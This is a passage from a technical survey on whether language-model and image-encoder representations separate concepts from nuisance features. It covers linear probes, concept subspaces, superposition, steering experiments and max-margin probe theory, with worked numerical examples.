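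LEACE generally uses a non-orthogonal projection, which suits complementary subspaces. In z', if the two directions are known, such a projection computes gender as the dot product with (1, −2) and subtracts that amount along (1, 0). Both nurses become (2, 1), their original nuisance component.

### Blocks that only a nonlinear function can separate

The loosest version requires two functions of z, which need not be linear. One changes only with the concept, the other changes only with everything else, and together they determine z. Applying any invertible map to z, even a nonlinear one, preserves this property, because applying the map's inverse before each function recovers the original values.

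If z = (g + p², p), where p varies continuously, then z₁ − z₂² recovers g and z₂ recovers p, so the blocks are separable. But a linear probe with weights (w₁, w₂) computes w₁g + w₁p² + w₂p, which doesn't depend on p only if both weights are zero. Any linear probe that responds to g therefore also responds to p. A researcher who assumes this version has to allow a nonlinear probe, or find the blocks first and then probe one of them.

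von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study blocks of this kind for image encoders trained without labels. The training uses altered copies of each image, for example crops or copies with distorted colours, and pushes the encoder to give copies of the same image similar vectors. In their model, hidden factors (c, s) generate each image. The content c stays the same in every altered copy, while some or all of the style factors s may change. They prove that, under certain conditions, training recovers the content up to an invertible map: the learned block is some function of c from which one could compute c again.

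If the concept is part of the content, such as an object's shape, any probe on a recovered content block is unaffected by style, because the block contains no information about style. A linear probe may still be inaccurate. With two content factors, for example, the unknown map from the true factors to the block could twist the plane so that a straight boundary between two classes becomes a spiral.

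Their theorem guarantees recovery of the content block only, so assuming that both blocks can be recovered goes beyond what they prove. A concept that the alterations change, such as colour, belongs to style and falls outside the guarantee. Their model also allows content to influence style, so an intervention meant to change only the content block has to hold style fixed, just as an intervention on gender had to hold profession fixed.

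### Adding statistical independence

A researcher can add statistical independence to any of the four versions, so that knowing the value of one block gives no information about the other. If the blocks are independent and the concept label depends only on the concept block, the nuisance block can't predict the label, which removes the spurious correlation that a probe could otherwise learn.

Unlike the other requirements, independence depends on the data as well as the encoder. In the invented biographies, the two blocks would become independent if we discarded female nurses and male surgeons until each profession had equal numbers of women and men, without changing the encoder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not require independence, because the factors behind real images often depend on each other. It is safest to state independence as a separate requirement and name the dataset it applies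 to.

### A concept subspace in a language model

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), Guerner, Liu and colleagues apply the orthogonal version to language models. A language model turns a text into a vector h and uses h to assign a probability to each possible next word. They write h as the sum of h∥, its part in a concept subspace, and h⊥, its part in the orthogonal complement. Because their concepts are properties of the next word, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, they can measure what h contains from the model's own predictions, without training a probe.

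Requiring h⊥ to contain no information about the concept is too strict when there is a spurious correlation. In one example, one axis of h encodes the number of a verb and the other encodes which verb it is. "Walk" occurs 30% of the time and is always plural, while "go" occurs 70% of the time and is always singular, so knowing the verb is enough to determine the number. Even after the number axis is correctly deleted, the remaining axis contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Only deleting both axes would remove that information.

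Guerner and colleagues avoid this by breaking the correlation artificially. They draw h∥ from one text and h⊥ independently from another, add the two, and compute the model's predictions from the sum. Some of these combinations would never arise from real text, such as the verb "walk" with the singular part. If the subspace is right, the model predicts "walks", and the verb axis no longer gives information about number. They acknowledge that independence probably never holds in practice, and they need it only so that the correct subspace gets the best score.

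Using the recombined vectors, they state four criteria:

- Erasure: h⊥ gives almost no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: h∥ gives almost all the information about the concept that h gives.
- Containment: for a given value of the concept, h∥ gives almost no information about which word comes next.
- Stability: for a given value of the concept, h⊥ gives almost all the information about the next word that h gives.

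Finding the subspace that best meets these criteria was computationally intractable, so Guerner and colleagues estimated subspaces with LEACE and scored them afterwards. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the mean scores across all concepts and models were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. Verb number scored above average on erasure, at 0.78 in GPT-2 large and 0.76 in Llama 2, and deleting it barely affected other information. They could not tell whether the scores were imperfect because LEACE had picked up spurious correlations or because the models encode the concepts nonlinearly.

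They also used the subspaces to control the models. Replacing h∥ with the corresponding part of a vector from a singular or plural context made both models prefer the requested verb form almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same procedure failed for grammatical gender in a French model. Steering worked for verb number even though the subspace fell well short of the criteria, so successful steering is not evidence of a complete separation.

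Requiring an orthogonal split is also restrictive, because no such split in z' lets a researcher swap the gender part without changing profession. Swapping the component along (1, −2) changes the profession value, as in the steering example. Swapping the component along (1, 0) replaces the sum z_p + 2z_m with the other text's sum, which includes that text's profession value.

### An inner product that makes concepts orthogonal

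Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles. The usual dot product is only one option. For z', we can define the inner product of a and b as a·Mb, where the matrix M has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 5). Then M(2, 1) = (0, 1), so the gender direction (1, 0) and the profession direction (2, 1) have an inner product of zero and are now orthogonal. M also converts each changing direction into the matching reading direction, with M(1, 0) = (1, −2) for gender and M(2, 1) = (0, 1) for profession.

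Any two complementary subspaces are orthogonal under some inner product, so the second and third versions differ only in whether the researcher has fixed the inner product in advance. A researcher who claims that a model represents two concepts orthogonally needs an independent reason for choosing the inner product.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives such a reason for the last layer of a language model. The model represents a text x by a vector λ(x) and each word y by a vector γ(y), and the probability that y is the next word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all such pairs, including "woman" and "man", are parallel, we can read gender from λ(x) by taking its dot product with their common direction.

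Park and colleagues call this an ideal probe because it does not pick up correlated concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, an ordinary gender probe could learn to predict gender from the language of the text, but this correlation would not affect the difference between "queen" and "king".

Adding the changing direction to λ(x) raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds for other concepts. This only makes sense for concepts that can each be changed without changing the other, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). English versus French and English versus Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. Park and colleagues prove that a concept's changing direction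 has a positive dot product with its own reading direction and a zero dot product with the reading direction of every causally separable concept.

The model's predictions do not determine which inner product to use, because multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by A⁻ᵀ changes the angles between concepts but leaves the model's probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They prove that, given enough such concepts, this inner product converts each reading direction into the corresponding changing direction. Changing directions can then be found from pairs of words that differ in one concept, which are much easier to find than pairs of texts that do.

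To estimate the inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on any causally separable concept. This assumption applies to the list of words, not to running text, where such correlations are common. Under it, the inner product is given by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, up to a set of free scaling factors that they set to 1 without a principled reason.

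For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts such as verb forms. Adding the gender direction to the vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

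*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the orthogonality result. Using the inverse covariance whitens the word vectors, meaning that it linearly transforms them to have equal variance in every direction. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and whitening makes word vectors nearly perpendicular too. The paper reports the same near-orthogonality between categories of randomly chosen words, in a matrix of untrained random word vectors, and between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

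This objection seems right, and it extends to part of the steering evidence. Adding a gender direction to λ(x) changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" in proportion to the inner product between the gender direction and the difference between those two words' vectors. If nearly all inner products are close to zero by default, off-target effects will also be small by default. The objection doesn't undermine the finding that word pairs for one concept share a direction, because random pairs did not show this.

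Even without the objection, the method has a narrow range. It covers only concepts that a pair of single words can express, which excludes ones such as truthfulness, and Park and colleagues do not extend it to the intermediate layers that researchers often probe. For some vectors inside a model, an orthogonality claim may not describe how the model functions. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention layers, which compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors, applying a suitable pair of invertible maps to the queries and keys changes the angles among the keys without changing any output.

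### Matching the version to the claim

None of the four versions establishes that the model uses the concept, so the claims in the table are about reading, weights and editing. Each claim also needs evidence that its version holds for the encoder in question.

| Version | Transformations that preserve it | Clean probe | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | Reordering; invertible maps within each block | Zero weight on every nuisance coordinate | Particular coordinates belong to the concept, and the probe's weights show whether it uses any others |
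| Orthogonal subspaces | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | Weight vector lies in the concept subspace | A direction or subspace belongs to the concept; if it is a single line, the same direction reads and changes the concept |
| Complementary subspaces | Any invertible linear map | Weight vector gives zero on every nuisance direction | A linear probe can read the concept without responding to the nuisance; steering or deletion needs a separate estimate of the changing direction |
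| Blocks separable by nonlinear functions | Any invertible map | Possibly no linear one; a nonlinear probe that depends only on the concept block | The concept is recoverable separately from the rest; linear weights and directions need not have any meaning |

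## Reasons to expect or doubt separation in a trained encoder

Developers do not normally train a language model to keep concepts apart, so a researcher who assumes any of the four versions needs a reason to expect it. One possible reason is that training a model to predict the next word may be enough to make it represent concepts linearly. To predict well, the model has to track the properties of the text that bear on the next word, and its last layer turns them into predictions through dot products, which are linear.

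### What predicting the next word implies

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turn this intuition into a theorem. In their model of language, a combination c of discrete concept values, such as "woman" and "nurse", generates both the text so far, x, and the next word, t. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. As in the work of Park and colleagues, the probability of t is proportional to exp(z·γ(t)), where z is the last-layer vector for x and γ(t) is the vector for t. The theorem is that, approximately,

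z ≈ Aℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x), the log probability given the text, for every combination of concept values. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts.

The proof equates two expressions for the same log-odds. In the language model, the log-odds of t against a reference word t₀ are z·(γ(t) − γ(t₀)), which is linear in z. In the data, Bayes' rule gives, for any combination c,

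log p(t | x) = log p(t | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, t).

If we average over the combinations that usually accompany t, the first term becomes a constant for that word and the second becomes a weighted sum of the entries of ℓ(x). If the third term is negligible, each word gives one linear equation relating z to ℓ(x), and enough different words determine z.

The assumptions are demanding. The model's predictions have to match the true probabilities. The concepts have to account for everything that links the text to the next word, so a surname that predictably follows a first name would need a concept of its own. The text and the next word together have to leave almost no doubt about the concepts.

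Liu and colleagues also require enough words with sufficiently different meanings, which they express by requiring two square matrices to be invertible. One contains differences between word vectors and has a row for every combination of concept values, so z needs that many coordinates. Twelve binary concepts already have 4,096 combinations, which is a typical length for z. The other matrix contains differences between the probabilities p(c | t) for different words. It can never be invertible, because each column sums to zero. This error looks harmless, because A then loses only a constant added to every entry of ℓ(x), which we can restore because probabilities sum to one.

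In the 1,000 invented biographies, 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. Suppose that wording about gender and wording about profession contribute separate evidence. The entry of ℓ(x) for female nurses minus the entry for male nurses is then the evidence from the gender wording plus log 4 (about 1.39), the log odds that a nurse is a woman. The evidence about profession cancels, so a linear probe that computes this difference responds only to the gender wording. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect complementary subspaces, but not orthogonal subspaces or separate coordinates, because A can stretch and mix the entries of ℓ(x) in any way.

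Even when the encoder satisfies every assumption, training may not find this clean probe. If a biography contains no wording about gender, the log-odds of "woman" are +1.39 for a nurse and −1.39 for a surgeon, so a probe predicts gender better if it also uses profession, a nuisance feature.

Liu and colleagues also consider pairs of texts that differ in one concept and leave little doubt about the value of any concept. For a binary concept, the representations of all such pairs should differ along the same direction, and a probe for that concept should respond to it. They tested this with 27 concepts from Park and colleagues on models from the LLaMA, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families. When they multiplied the difference vectors by the probe weights, the result was close to an identity matrix, so each probe responded to its own concept and hardly at all to the others. This evidence is weaker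 than it looks because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default, which is also the objection to Park and colleagues' orthogonality result, and because the probes were fitted to the same pairs that supplied the differences.

A list of every combination of concepts quickly becomes unmanageable. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace it with the log probabilities of each concept's values taken separately, so 20 binary concepts need 40 entries instead of more than a million. This requires the text alone to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. It also requires different next words to suggest nearly the same concepts, with the permitted difference shrinking to zero as the doubt does. They defend this second condition by arguing that a single word relates to only a few concepts. But "he" and "she" differ sharply in what they imply about gender,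 so the condition seems least plausible for the words that matter most to a gender probe.

Under the new theorem, z is a linear mixture of log probabilities, which doesn't by itself guarantee separation. If the concepts' directions are linearly independent, the mixture yields complementary subspaces. If there are more concepts than coordinates, many different sets of log probabilities produce the same z, and recovering the right one requires a further assumption. Liu, Gao and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are active in any text, and train a network to unmix z on that basis. The network's features had correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80 with the outputs of supervised linear probes, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. This comparison can't show whether the probes themselves were clean, because it used them as the standard.

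### Recovering concepts from an embedding

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, assume that an image encoder's output, or embedding, is e = Ds, where s lists the factors behind the image, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, and D is an invertible matrix. Under this assumption, the factors already occupy complementary subspaces. The paper asks when a researcher without labels can find a matrix M that undoes D, leaving each factor in its own coordinate, up to order and scale. If the researcher finds M, the separate coordinates are in Me rather than in the embedding itself.

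Whether the factors can be separated depends on their properties. Principal component analysis finds them if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along orthogonal directions. Independent component analysis doesn't require orthogonal directions, but the factors must be statistically independent and at most one can be Gaussian. For correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues use the way images are composed. One of their two methods works if each factor affects different pixels and the encoder ignores changes that no factor could cause. Text has no obvious equivalent of pixels.

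They also trained a classifier on pictures of coloured shapes and scored how well individual directions in its six-dimensional embedding matched individual factors, with 1 as a perfect match. When the factors were uncorrelated, the embedding's own coordinates scored 0.29, and independent component analysis raised this to 0.65. When the floor and background colours were correlated, independent component analysis raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.31, while the pixel-based method reached 0.39. Ordinary training had not put the factors on separate coordinates, although a linear map could partly separate them.

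*Learning Interpretable Concepts* has the more modest goal of recovering only the concepts a researcher cares about. It uses one general dataset and several filtered ones, each favouring certain values of certain concepts, such as pictures of mostly dark red objects. The underlying factors may produce the data through any smooth nonlinear function that never maps two different sets of factor values to the same output. If the datasets are varied enough, any two models that fit all of them agree on the value of each chosen concept, up to order, scale and shift. Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets, so five concepts need about seven, even if the underlying factors have 1,000 dimensions.

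This result guarantees a linear readout that responds only to the concept's value, but it recovers nothing outside the span of the chosen concepts, so it does not identify a nuisance block. It also may not apply to a real language model. The paper argues that the training data of large models are diverse enough to essentially meet its conditions, but does not check this.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

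Independent component analysis fails for Gaussian factors because rotating them leaves no trace in the data. Suppose two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, generate images, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

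which are also independent and standard normal. A generator that takes u and v, rotates them back and draws the same picture produces exactly the same distribution of images. An encoder with s₁ and s₂ as its coordinates is disentangled if those are the true factors and entangled if the true factors are u and v.

Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For a set of independent factors, they construct an alternative set with the same distribution. The key step, as *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, is that a change in any one original factor changes all of the alternative ones. A representation that is disentangled for one set is therefore entangled for the other, and no method that uses only the images can determine which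 set is correct, even with unlimited data.

The theorem does not show that labelled concepts are entangled. If annotators label each image by the sign of s₁, the labels follow s₁ rather than u, so they distinguish between the two. The proof also does not establish how any particular encoder behaves. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that some models may naturally converge on the true factors, because real data have structure that the theorem does not take into account. Rotations among the nuisance factors do not matter for a concept probe either, since its output must not depend on any of them.

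Even with labels for the concept, the nuisance block remains uncertain. If the true second factor is s₂ multiplied by the sign of s₁, the factors and labels have the same distribution as before. But a coordinate equal to s₂ then changes sign when the concept changes, as y_p·s did in the earlier example with formal and informal biographies.

### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition, the storing of more concepts than a representation has dimensions, is a more direct threat to linear probes because it affects labelled concepts too. The simplest example has three concepts in a plane, each with its own unit vector, at 120 degrees to one another:

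v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose an encoder represents three concepts along directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ in a plane. If the concepts are active with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, then z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. A linear probe that responds only to the first concept needs weights w with w·v₂ = 0 and w·v₃ = 0. But v₂ and v₃ span the plane, so only w = 0 satisfies both conditions, and a probe with zero weights cannot detect any concept. Every linear probe that responds to the first concept therefore also responds to at least one of the others. The three concepts cannot occupy separate coordinates, orthogonal subspaces or complementary subspaces.

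The concept may still be readable if few concepts are active at once. Suppose strengths are never negative and only one concept is active at a time. A probe with weights v₁ outputs a₁ when the first concept is active, −a₂/2 when the second is, and −a₃/2 when the third is. The sign of the output is therefore enough to tell whether the first concept is active, even though the other concepts also affect the output.

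With two concepts active, it can fail. If a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 1, the output is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which wrongly indicates that the first concept is absent. A nonlinear rule still works:

a₁ = ⅔ × (v₁·z − the smallest of v₁·z, v₂·z and v₃·z).

Here the three dot products are −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7, and the rule gives ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4. The loosest version of the assumption therefore holds as long as at least one concept is inactive. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and z = 0, the same as when none are active, so no probe can tell the two cases apart.

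*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to argue that a model can represent concepts linearly without making them accessible to a linear probe. With enough dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions keep the interference between concepts small. But the number of dimensions needed for linear recovery grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts, while the number needed for nonlinear recovery grows roughly in proportion to the number of active concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the paper estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery 20,000, compared with 4,096 in a typical model. These estimates are only rough, because they appear to set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1.

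Superposition can also make a probe fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In the plane, suppose each training example contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and the label records whether a₁ is above 0.5. A probe with weights v₁ − v₃ outputs 1.5a₁ on the first pair and −1.5a₃ on the second, so a threshold of 0.75 classifies every training example correctly. When concepts 1 and 3 appear together, the probe outputs 1.5(a₁ − a₃). If both strengths are independently and evenly spread between 0 and 1, it misses three-quarters of the positive cases because concept 3 lowers its output.

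Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran tests of this kind on simulated data with up to 10,000 concepts. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which learns a direction for each concept and then, for each input, searches for a few active concepts that add up to z. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for linear probes. With many more concepts, sparse coding learned poor directions and fell behind the linear probes. When given the true directions, it scored about 0.97 regardless of the number of concepts, so z did contain the information needed to identify them.

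Barin-Pacela and colleagues found little difference between linear probes and sparse coding on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text-classification tasks, three of them built from the biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues, linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%. None of these tasks withheld combinations of concepts from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark for natural text does. The results suggest that superposition does little harm to probes on familiar data, but the risk from new combinations remains untested.

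### Concepts that need more than one direction

A single concept can also need more than one direction to represent it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent enough to count as two features. Days of the week arranged in a circle can't be split this way, because most days need both coordinates and knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

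Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

A circle is consistent with all four versions, because a concept block can have two coordinates and a concept subspace can be a plane. It contradicts the further assumption, common in probing and steering, that the concept subspace is a line. No single vector moves every day to the next, because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in different directions. Within the plane, a linear probe can separate the weekend from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because the two groups interleave around the circle.

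The three linear versions of the assumption fail when the representation of a property curves into directions that the concept needs, as in the vector (g + p², p) from the previous section. Engels and colleagues propose a model that conflicts less with separation, in which z is a sum of many low-dimensional features in nearly orthogonal subspaces. But they also suppose that there are far more features than dimensions, so exact separation can fail for the same reason as in the three-vector example.

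Newer evidence suggests that the weekday plane is close to orthogonal to the subspace for at least one related concept, time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined a clock time with a day. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a time-of-day direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta et al. conclude that the model represents the days as seven separate states, with nothing meaningful in between.

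The day is less neatly separated from the rest of the text. Using web page excerpts that ended with a day of the week, Gupta and colleagues found that vectors for the same day were scattered across the weekday plane by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. They then ended every excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days together. This shift lies partly within the weekday plane, so it violates the orthogonal version of the assumption.

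The shared shift could be compatible with complementary subspaces if the context also affects another part of the vector, which a probe could use to cancel the shift. But complementary subspaces can't explain the remaining scatter, which depends on the day and the context jointly. A joint effect would have to lie in both subspaces, and the only vector they share is zero.

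## Fitting a linear probe when the assumption holds

Even when an encoder satisfies the strictest version of the assumption, training may not produce the clean probe. Kumar and colleagues prove this for max-margin probes. When the concept block z_p is already enough, using the nuisance block z_m can't improve such a probe's training accuracy, but it can increase the margin.

### The condition at the margin points

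The proof needs one more condition, Assumption 3.3, which Kumar and colleagues call spurious correlation. It requires the nuisance block to separate the concept labels on some subset of the training points. That is, for some vector ε_m and constant b_m,

y_p(ε_m·z_m + b_m) > 0

for every point in the subset. Lemma 3.1 applies this condition to the margin points of the clean probe, meaning the probe with the largest margin among those that use only z_p. If the nuisance block separates the labels at those points, and the features are centred on zero so that the probe needs no constant, then the max-margin probe on the whole representation is

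w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m, with w_m ≠ 0.

The lemma requires nothing of the nuisance features at any other training point. Four points are enough to illustrate it.

| Point (z_p, z_m) | Label | Output with clean weights (1, 0) | Output with max-margin weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | −3 | −1 |

A point's distance from the boundary is the size of the probe's output at that point divided by the length of the weight vector. The clean weights have length 1, so the nearest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at distance 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have length 0.71, so all four points are at distance 1.41.

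Both probes classify every training point correctly, but only the clean probe correctly classifies a new positive point at (1, −2). It outputs 1, while the max-margin probe outputs 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

In this example, the nuisance feature does not correlate with the concept label. Its sign matches the label at two points and differs at the other two. If the main-task label is the sign of z_m, the predictive correlation κ is 0.5. Kumar and colleagues use κ as a practical measure of Assumption 3.3, but κ is an average over the whole dataset, while the lemma depends only on the margin points.

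### Tilting the clean probe

The proof starts with the clean weights w, scaled so that y_p(w·z_p) is 1 at the margin points and more than 1 everywhere else. It then tilts them slightly towards the nuisance block. Let ε be a unit vector in the nuisance block that separates the labels at the margin points. For any α between 0 and 1, the tilted probe is

α(w·z_p) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(ε·z_m).

The squared length of its weight vector is α²‖w‖² + (1 − α²)‖w‖² = ‖w‖², the same as before. A larger output on the correct side therefore means a larger distance from the boundary.

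For a tilt by a small angle θ, α = cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 and √(1 − α²) = sin θ ≈ θ. Each margin point loses about θ²/2 from the concept term and gains about ‖w‖βθ from the nuisance term, where β = y_p(ε·z_m) is positive by assumption. However small β is, the gain exceeds the loss when θ is small enough.

The other points start with outputs above 1. The nuisance term may move some of them towards the boundary, but a small enough tilt keeps them all above 1, because the training set is finite and so the smallest excess over 1 is positive. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the best clean probe, so the max-margin probe cannot be clean.

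In the four-point example, the tilted weights are (α, √(1 − α²)). With α = 0.8 they are (0.8, 0.6), and the correct-side outputs are 1.4 at the clean probe's margin points and 1.8 at the other two, (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The margin is largest at α = 0.71, where all four outputs are 1.41. At α = 0.6, the outputs at those last two points fall to 1, so the margin is no larger than the clean probe's.

Kumar and colleagues prove the same result with the two blocks swapped. A profession classifier trained on a disentangled representation can therefore give weight to gender even when the profession features alone would suffice.

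### When the probe stays clean

If we add a positive point at (1, −1) and a negative point at (−1, 1), the clean probe has four margin points, and the nuisance feature no longer separates their labels. With weights w_p and w_m, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) require w_p + w_m ≥ 1 and w_p − w_m ≥ 1. Summing these inequalities gives w_p ≥ 1, so the shortest weight vector is (1, 0), and the max-margin probe is clean again.

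Lemma B.2 states that when the concept block has only one coordinate, Assumption 3.3 is necessary as well as sufficient. If the concept block is a single number, y_p·z_p has the same value at every margin point of the clean probe. A max-margin probe that uses the nuisance block is no longer than the clean probe, so its concept weight must be smaller. At each of those margin points, the concept term then contributes less than 1, and the nuisance term has to make up the difference. The nuisance term must therefore have the correct sign at all of them, which is what Assumption 3.3 requires. (The published proof considers only pairs of margin points and so misses some cases in which z_m has several coordinates, but this argument covers them.)

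With two concept coordinates, the nuisance feature no longer has to separate the labels of the margin points to increase the margin. Suppose one positive example has z_p = (1, 1) and z_m = 2, another has z_p = (1, −1) and z_m = −1, and each has a negative counterpart with all the signs reversed. The clean probe has weights (1, 0) on the concept block, and all four examples are margin points at distance 1. The nuisance feature does not separate their labels, but weights proportional to (13, −3, 2), where the last number is the nuisance weight, give a margin of about 1.04. The margin increases because the probe adjusts its concept weights while also using the nuisance feature.

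On real-valued features, Assumption 3.3 may hold by chance. With one concept coordinate and a probe that can learn a constant, there is typically one nearest example on each side of the boundary, and any difference in their nuisance features separates them. With d_p concept coordinates, there are typically at most d_p + 1 margin points, and at least d_p nuisance features can separate almost any arrangement of them. The assumption can therefore hold without any systematic association between the nuisance and the concept, which makes the name "spurious correlation" misleading.

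Centring the features on zero matters little, because the tilting argument still works when the clean probe has a constant term, as long as the tilt can also include b_m. Lemma 3.1 also requires separable data, but separability makes it harder to show that a probe uses the nuisance. If the concept block cannot classify every example, nuisance features may improve accuracy, which is a more ordinary reason for a probe to use them.

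### How large the nuisance weight is

Lemma 3.1 shows that the nuisance weight is nonzero but gives no lower bound on its size. Suppose every z_m in the four-point example is divided by 10. The max-margin weights are then proportional to (1, 0.1), so in the original units the output is proportional to z_p + 0.01z_m. The lemma still applies, but the probe now classifies the new point (1, −2) correctly. Rescaling a coordinate can greatly change how much a max-margin probe relies on the nuisance block, even though it does not affect whether the representation is disentangled.

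Lemma 3.1 generalises a result from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). The earlier result, unlike the lemma, bounds the weight. The paper studies image classifiers rather than probes, and its standard example is telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The animal's shape plays the role of the concept block, and the background is the nuisance feature. The result relies on three restrictions that Lemma 3.1 does not need: the background is a single feature with two values, −B and B; shape and background are independent within each class; and, as observed in image data, classifying more examples by shape alone takes a longer weight vector.

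The four-point example violates their independence condition because, among the positive points, z_m is 1 when z_p is 1 and −1 when z_p is 3. Nagarajan and colleagues show what the condition excludes with a similar example, in which the two features sum to 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

Their bound compares two weight vectors that use shape alone. One is the shortest that gives every training example a correct-side output of at least 1. The other has to do so only for the minority, such as cows on sand, whose background suggests the wrong class. If r is the length of the minority vector divided by the length of the full one, and B = 1, then roughly

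1 − 2√r ≤ w_m ≤ 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. If the classifier outputs 1 for a cow on grass, moving the cow to sand lowers the output by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify it. With r = 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11. When r is small, the classifier needs only small weights on shape to handle the minority, so it can rely on the background for most of the majority and keep its overall weight vector short. The full theorem includes correction terms, and Nagarajan and colleagues do not claim that the bounds are tight.

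A max-margin classifier can also ignore a strongly correlated nuisance feature. In the 1,000 invented biographies, the ideal encoder places every person at a corner of a square, (±1, ±1), and all four combinations of gender and profession occur. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that, with this geometry, the classifier gives the nuisance feature no weight, however unequal the groups are. In this example, a single male nurse would be enough to prevent the classifier from using profession.

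A probe trained by gradient descent on the same biographies still uses profession for a long time. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so each step moves the weights along the average of y_p·z, which includes the correlation between profession and gender. Later gradients are too small to correct this quickly. Soudry and colleagues proved that convergence is slow, and Nagarajan and colleagues show that a stronger spurious correlation makes it even slower.

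Their analysis uses the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss late in training. If the nuisance agrees with the label on a share p of the examples and B = 1, the nuisance weight cannot exceed ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). For the biographies, where p = κ = 0.8, this limit is 0.69. The concept weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The nuisance weight is still about 10% of the concept weight at t = 1,000 and about 5% at t = 1,000,000. A fixed penalty on large weights stops the concept weight from growing, so longer training then never makes the nuisance weight negligible.

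Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that having all four combinations in the data offers little protection when there are many other nuisance coordinates. In their simulation, one coordinate equals the label exactly. A second has size 10 and the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a logistic classifier on 1,000 examples, more than the number of coordinates. It classified all of its training data correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the second coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A probe that used only the first coordinate would have scored 100%.

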